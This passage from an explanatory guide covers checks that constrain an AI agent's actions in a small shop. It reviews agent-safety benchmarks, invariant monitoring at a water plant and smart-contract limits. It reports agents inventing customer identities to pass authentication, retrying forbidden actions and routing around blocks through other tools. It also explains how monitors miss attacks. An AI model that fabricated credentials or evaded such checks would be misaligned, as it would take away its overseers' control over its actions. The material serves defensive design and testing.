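C3 avoids most of these difficulties for the shop's payment keys. If the agent cannot read a key, the key cannot influence what the agent writes, so the agent's email needs no labels to protect the keys. Labels would still improve the hourly search of the other machines, which looks for the text of the keys and so misses a copy inside a compressed log file. A label would have followed the key into that file. Labelling every file on every server would be a large project, but the owners can get much of the benefit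 by treating everything that leaves the payment server as secret.

The owners need one exception, because the server has to tell the shop whether a payment succeeded. That reply violates a strict definition of secrecy because it depends on the key: an invalid key would have produced a refusal. Security researchers call a deliberate exception like this declassification, and somebody has to judge how much it reveals. "Paid" and "refused" reveal almost nothing. But the same exception would let through an error message that repeats the whole request, including the key, so the owners should allow only a short list of fixed replies.

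## Testing the constraints and what tests have found

Now that the shop's owners have placed their checks, they need to find out whether the checks work. The number of commands a check has blocked is a poor guide, though it is the easiest number to collect. If a check has blocked nothing, the agent may never have issued a command that should be blocked, or somebody may have switched the check off.

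### What to measure

Four other measures are more informative.

| Measure | How the shop can get it |
|---|---|
| Violations by any route | A separate program reads the state after every change and counts the times C1, C2 or C3 is false, whatever made it false |
| Wrongly refused actions | A person reviews the refusals and counts those that prevented no harm |
| Safe success | The share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal and violates nothing on the way |
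| Conduct after a refusal | The log of the agent's next few calls |

The program that counts violations has to be independent of the check. If the shop's reservation program has an incomplete list of cloud accounts, a count based on the same list will show no overspending, even if there was some on the missing accounts. The perfect conformance figures for SOTERIA and Agent-C don't come from an independent count.

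For the third measure, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, split an agent's success rate into a safe part and an unsafe part. Let Rᵢ be 1 if task *i* ends in the right state and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in it. Over *n* tasks,

safe success = (1/*n*) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

and unsafe success is the rest of the success rate. Suppose the shop's agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks and breaks a constraint in 15 of those 60. If a new gate turns all 15 into failures, the success rate falls from 60% to 45%, which looks like damage, but safe success is 45% before and after.

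Wrong refusals can be reported as a share of harmless changes or as a share of all refusals, and the two figures can give opposite impressions. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless changes and 2 harmful ones, and a gate refuses both harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. The gate has refused only 0.4% of the harmless changes, but 40 of its 42 refusals, about 95%, were wrong. An engineer who reads them will soon stop taking them seriously.

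Zero violations in a test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true chance of a violation is *p* per run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 1%, which at 1,000 tasks a year could mean losing the order records ten times a year. The shop therefore has to attack the check itself, because it cannot establish C1 by watching the agent behave well.

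### Gates that read an airline's database

In τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, an agent changes and cancels airline bookings for simulated customers. The agent must follow the airline's written policy, but the tools do not enforce it, so a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket succeeds like any other. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of the failures by an agent built on the small model gpt-4o-mini left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error, so nothing would have alerted the agent or anyone reading its log.

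They then put four gates in front of the tools. Each is a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database, without changing anything or using a model. It either allows the call or refuses it and returns a reason. The cancellation gate, for example, checks the fare class, booking time, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 50 tasks, each run five times. A repeat with new random seeds and 15 runs per task gave 30.8% and 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the estimated chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task rising from 8% to 26%.

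Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate refused something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be noise.

With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test. gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs.

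The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change. They also took a set of five gates, including one left out of the main test, and removed each in turn.

| What the gate refuses | Refusals | Right | Change in success without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
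| Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Changes that break the basic economy rules (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. The passenger gate was never wrong, yet the agent did better without it, perhaps by chance or because the agent did not know what to do after a correct refusal. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the improvement, but removing it lowered performance by only 2 points. The gains were concentrated in tasks where gates fired, so that is better evidence that the method works.

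Gates added little where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be chance, and part of it came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected retries. On a separate benchmark of tool calls, a gate never fired in 200 entries because bad calls mostly returned errors anyway. These results favour building the refusal into the resource, as the shop does with its backup storage, because a separate gate is then redundant.

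The measured gain also depends on the choice of test tasks. On eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues had picked because this kind of failure was common in them, the gain in the same run was 30 points instead of 12.4. They wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the tasks they had been studying, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

### What the airline result says about states

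The airline gates are action rules that also read the state. This mattered in one task where a customer who was not entitled to cancel lied about the circumstances, including when he booked. Agents without the gate solved the task at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with it succeeded in all 16. The gate took the booking time from the database, which the customer could not alter, not from what he said.

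The result is therefore good evidence for checking a proposed change against recorded facts instead of the model's beliefs, but the benchmark doesn't test unforeseen routes to a hazardous state because it has none. In the benchmark, an airline agent can cancel a booking only by calling the cancellation tool, so a gate on that tool covers every cancellation. An agent with a login to the airline's database could set the booking's status to "cancelled" directly and avoid the gate.

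The airline could cover that route by making the rule a condition on the stored row. A booking could have the status "cancelled" only if its recorded cancellation came within the permitted time after booking, or if another listed exemption applied. The database would then reject any change that broke the rule, whichever program made it. Nobody has compared the two forms of constraint on the same tasks, which would be the most useful experiment for anyone choosing between them.

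If a gate crashed, Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that their own bugs would not block legitimate work. That suits an experiment on bookings, but in the shop, a check that protects the last copy of the order records should block the call if it crashes.

### The "verifier tax"

Sah and colleagues got less encouraging results on the older τ-bench, running 50 airline and 115 retail tasks with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest arrangement, the model calls tools directly. In another, one copy of the model plans, a second proposes a call, and a third, the verifier, has the company's policy in its prompt and approves or rejects the call. After three rejections in a turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway.

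The verifier stopped up to 94% of the calls that broke policy, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Using the verifier took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as calling the tools directly, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call a "tax".

The comparison with the unverified agent does not support the conclusion that blocking unsafe actions makes an agent unable to do its job.

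| Model and tasks | Tasks finished, without → with verifier | Finished safely, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The models were poor at the tasks to begin with. Safe success was close to zero without the verifier, and the verifier hardly changed it. Runs with verifier rejections but no errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The rule that forces a proposal through after three rejections also had little effect. It applied in 28 of 1,980 runs, and only one of the 28 succeeded.

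### When "authenticated" is the false variable

In most of the unsafe successes, the agent made up the customer's identifying details, although the retail policy requires it to identify the customer before changing an order. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345. The system returned an account, the agent carried on, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

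A verifier with the published prompt would probably have approved this. The verifier is instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because agents establish identity by searching, and to reject database changes until the agent has confirmed who the customer is. Once the search has returned an account, the identity looks confirmed. Sah and colleagues' breakdown of violations fits this explanation. For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, they found invented identifiers in 93.7% of runs and no runs in which the agent changed an order before the identity step. This also helps explain how a verifier could intercept 94% of the violations it was looking for while almost every run contained a violation.

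A state constraint that used the same variable would have done no better. "No order changes unless the customer is authenticated" was true throughout, because the system had wrongly recorded the customer as authenticated. The airline's cancellation gate avoided this problem because the booking time was in a database that neither the customer nor the agent could edit. In the retail test, the fact that mattered was who was on the other end of the conversation, and no database held it.

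Sah and colleagues propose checking where each identifier came from and refusing any that does not appear in an earlier tool result, which amounts to attaching a history variable to each piece of data. They did not test this check. It would have stopped the search for John Doe, but as worded it would also refuse a postcode that the customer had just typed, so the permitted sources must include the customer's own messages.

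A thief who knows a customer's name and postcode would still pass. For a stronger constraint, the shop can have customers log in before the conversation starts, let the login server set the identity, and have the database return only that customer's orders. The agent then doesn't decide whether anyone is authenticated. C1's ledger of order numbers is kept where the agent can't access it for the same reason.

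### How much weight the finding can bear

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and graded the evidence with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each weakness, such as flawed methods, conflicting results, a narrow setting or too little data. They lowered the claim about the verifier tax three levels to "Very Low". It rests on a single study of one simulated domain, and they found no independent replication. The rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, though the effect may still exist.

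Seven of the nine main claims the reviewers graded received the same rating. These include the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance, which rests partly on Agent-C, and the claim about PROBGUARD's early warnings. The claim that no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, which rests on 16 agents and 2,000 test cases, reached "Moderate". GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "Low", and the reviewers note that readers who prefer that stricter start should move every rating down a level.

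Dantas and colleagues write that agents responded to blocks by finding other unsafe routes, which goes further than their source, the τ-bench study by Sah and colleagues. In that study's clearest example, nothing had blocked the agent. In the 28 runs with three straight rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent was stuck in a loop. Agents do sometimes get round obstacles, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, but the τ-bench study is weak evidence of this.

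Dantas and colleagues cite two other benchmarks with broadly similar findings, though neither tests a blocking mechanism. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety constraints. On the other, which tests agents that act in a physical environment, an agent built for safety did substantially better than ordinary ones. This suggests that the gap depends partly on how agents are designed.

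### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal blocks one change but leaves the agent's task unfinished. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' gate fired repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts. It proposed the forbidden change each time instead of looking for a permitted one.

Giving a reason with a refusal helps a little. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents gates whose rules a proof checker has verified, and compares a bare refusal with one that names the missing requirement. With bare refusals, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls, attempting 141 different actions. With reasons, it made 144 blocked calls, attempting 104. Across five models, the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly, for example after getting the customer's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The recovery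 rates are low partly because some refused actions were never permissible, so the agent was right to drop them.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a more active remedy, which responds to a blocked call by suggesting an exact call that would be allowed, either a step that has to come first or a corrected version of the blocked one. The shop's "drop table" filter, which returns instructions for archiving a table, is a simple example. However, whoever writes the suggestion has to know the permitted alternatives, and a check that recognises only a forbidden state may not include any. The restore test can detect that no complete copy would remain, but not why the agent wanted the disk space.

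The system also needs a way to end the retry loop. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that allows a set number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history. For the shop, this is much safer than Sah and colleagues' rule, which let the last proposal through so that test runs could continue.

Retrying can be hazardous because an agent that fails with one tool may switch to another that lacks the first one's safeguards. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents a framework, ARGUS, that attaches requirements to the effect of an operation, so they still apply when the agent changes its plan. Before an agent modifies a file, ARGUS checks that a separate, byte-identical copy of the original exists. Running a backup tool is not enough. This is the reasoning behind C1, and it answers the objection that agents route around blocks, provided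 trusted people have written requirements that cover the operation.

### Opponents who may try anything

Customer-service benchmarks give an agent about a dozen tools and seldom test whether a constraint holds against unforeseen ways of violating it. Two older fields do test this, because the people trying to violate the constraint are allowed to use any sequence of actions they can think of.

One is the protection of industrial plants. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs SWaT, a small but working water treatment plant, so that researchers can attack it. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, report on two events at which independent teams from industry and universities did so. The researchers had programmed invariants into the plant's controllers. Some apply only in a given condition. If the inlet valve is open, for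 instance, the flow meter behind it must show a flow. Others must always hold, such as the balance of water in a tank:

x(k+1) = x(k) + α(uᵢ(k) − uₒ(k))

Here x is the water level at step k, uᵢ and uₒ are the flows in and out, and α converts flow into a change of level. The program predicts the level from the flow meter readings and raises an alarm if the average gap between the prediction and the level sensor's reading exceeds a threshold.

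The balance can expose a falsified sensor. Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading at 500 mm while the tank is filling by 0.5 mm a second. After a minute the projected level is 530 mm, and the gap has averaged about 15 mm. The invariant does not depend on how the attacker got in. At the 2017 event, one team placed itself between the sensors and a controller and held the reading constant to hide a rising level, and the invariants detected the attack. However, an attacker who also falsified the flow meters to match would satisfy the equation.

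| Event | Attacks | Detected by invariants in the controllers | Detected by the same invariants at the central data store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | 10 | Not yet in use |
| 2017 | 31 | 21 | 24 |

Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 did not disturb the water process during the test. One of these turned the operators' screen grey, so they could not see the plant's state while it ran normally, and no invariant described that harm. Of the other two, one opened a valve in a part of the process that the invariants did not cover, and one ran a chemical pump when no invariant concerned the water's chemistry.

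The 2017 results depended on where the checks were placed. The controllers' checks could not detect three attacks that changed data only in the central store. Both versions of the checks missed a group of attacks that disconnected sensors for a few seconds, because a controller that receives no new value keeps the old one, and the old values satisfied the invariants.

Later work on the plant is a less demanding test. The university published a recording of seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks, which many researchers have used. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the attackers in the recording usually did not hide the changes they caused. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 41 attack instances, 18 of which had no observable influence on the process. *Learning from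 Mutants* (2018) used a simulator to test an invariant that a program had learned, and the invariant detected all 15 attacks that the simulator could reproduce. Two took time to detect, including one that lowered a tank's reading by only 1 mm a second.

Invariants can come from the plant's design or from its data. A comparison listed by CPS-VO, an online library for research on computer-controlled physical systems, found that neither source was adequate on its own.

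These results support the claim that one condition can catch attacks by many methods, from a reprogrammed controller to a hijacked wireless router. They apply to AI agents only in part. The plant's invariants raised alarms but did not block anything, so they are evidence only about detection. They also rely on conservation of mass, which has no equivalent on a server, so a shop has to deliberately build relations between its readings. The misses apply more directly, because a monitor of the shop's servers can also lack a constraint, sit in the wrong place or read a stale value.

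### Limits on smart contracts

The other field is a closer match for software. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money. Anyone may call it, and a caller can write another program that calls it many times in one transaction. The contract can check an invariant as it runs and cancel the whole transaction if the check fails. The money can be reached only through the contract, so the check is where a reference monitor should be.

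Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, studied 27 thefts that took more than $2 billion from 42 contracts. They collected 23 common kinds of limit and wrote a program that set each limit from the first 70% of a contract's history before the theft. They then recorded which thefts each limit would have stopped and how many of the remaining legitimate transactions it would have refused. They also judged by hand whether a thief who knew about the limit could have adapted the attack.

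| What the limit applies to | Thefts blocked, of 27 | Legitimate transactions refused | Blocked thefts that would still pay about as well for an informed thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processing allowance sent with a call | 18 | 2.4% | 17 |
| The money leaving at one time | 17 | 0.4% | 5 |
| The caller, which must be a user's account and not another contract | 15 | 0.2% | 0 |
| The total number of the contract's tokens | 7 | 7.9% | 0 |
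| The total amount on loan | 6 | 12.6% | 0 |

The limits in the last two rows are the nearest to state constraints. They blocked few thefts and refused many honest users, because the totals they cap grow as a contract becomes popular, and a cap based on past values can end up refusing everybody. But no thief could get round them and keep the full profit, although eight of those 13 thefts would still have made some profit. The limit on processing allowance blocked the most thefts, so a test with only old attacks would have ranked it first, but an informed thief could have evaded it in 17 of 18 cases by sending a different allowance with the call.

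The numbers are small, and a different rule for setting the totals could have changed them. Still, they are the best available evidence that a limit on the state can be harder to evade than a limit on the features of an action. They are also a reason not to derive limits from past behaviour. The shop's $5,000 limit is based on what the owners are willing to lose, so business growth alone will not make it block everything, and someone with authority can raise it.

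The theft from Harvest Finance, an investment service, shows why the timing of the check matters. In October 2020 a thief borrowed a large sum and used it to distort the price that Harvest relied on. The thief deposited 49.98 million units of a dollar-linked currency, received more shares than the deposit was worth, restored the price, and withdrew 50.30 million units. The thief did this three times within one transaction.

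| Moment in one round | Shares in existence |
|---|---|
| Before the deposit | 127.58 million |
| After the deposit | 179.04 million |
| After the withdrawal | 127.58 million |

Chen and colleagues calculate that a cap of 160 million shares would have made the theft unprofitable without blocking any past transaction. A program that compared the number of shares only before and after the theft would have found no change. Similarly, a trial run of an agent's script that tests only the final state will miss a violation that is reversed before the script ends.

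Chen and colleagues report combinations of limits that did better than any single limit. The best coverage was 23 of the 27 thefts, and one combination stopped about three-quarters of them while refusing less than 0.28% of legitimate transactions. At 300 changes a day, a 0.28% refusal rate would interrupt the shop's agent about once a day, and a 7.9% rate about 24 times.

*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) tests hand-written invariants against 28 real thefts, with one invariant for each theft. Every invariant made its theft fail at the vulnerable step. The method also replays each contract's history before the attack to find what else the invariant would have refused. Because people wrote the invariants knowing how each theft had worked, the results show that a condition a program could check would have stopped each theft, but not whether the developers would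 have thought of it beforehand.

Much of that thinking probably has to be specific to one system. Chen and colleagues gathered 2,181 invariants from 63 professional contract audits, and about half applied only to a single project.

An agent usually isn't trying to break the constraint, so it should violate it less often than a thief who profits from doing so. But in Chen and colleagues' study, many honest users could get past a limit by splitting a payment into smaller ones, while splitting often did not help a thief who had to repay a loan within the same transaction. In the shop, an agent can split a harmful purchase into small orders as easily as a useful one, which is why C2 limits the total. Contracts can also cancel everything in a transaction, including payments, which the shop cannot do.

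### Testing the shop's checks

The owners can borrow methods from each field, working on a copy of the shop that holds invented customers and test payment keys:

1. **Replay past work.** Run last month's legitimate changes against the constraints and count the refusals before switching the checks on.
2. **Try the known routes without the agent.** Using the agent's credentials, a person tries every way of destroying the orders table that the owners have listed, including a scheduled deletion. The independent program then checks whether a complete copy survives each time.
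3. **Falsify the readings.** Freeze the billing figure, feed the monitor yesterday's list of backups and disconnect it for ten minutes. The agent should lose permission to spend or delete within the time that the margins allow.
4. **Invite an opponent.** Somebody who did not design the checks gets the agent's credentials, a description of the defences and a week to make C1, C2 or C3 false by any means.
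5. **Run the agent on tasks with a tempting shortcut.** The disk is full, and deleting backups is the quickest way to free space. The owners record safe success and what the agent does after each refusal.

The copy cannot show whether the real backup storage has its lock switched on, so the owners have to test the real lock directly. They put a worthless file in the real storage under the same lock and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. If the deletion succeeds, they learn that C1 is unprotected without losing anything of value.

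The owners should repeat the tests whenever they change the agent's model, tools or permissions. In the airline study, three tasks went worse with the gates after Reddy and colleagues switched from the small model to the stronger one. The opponent's week of testing is the most expensive item, but it is the only one in which anyone looks for routes missing from the owners' list.
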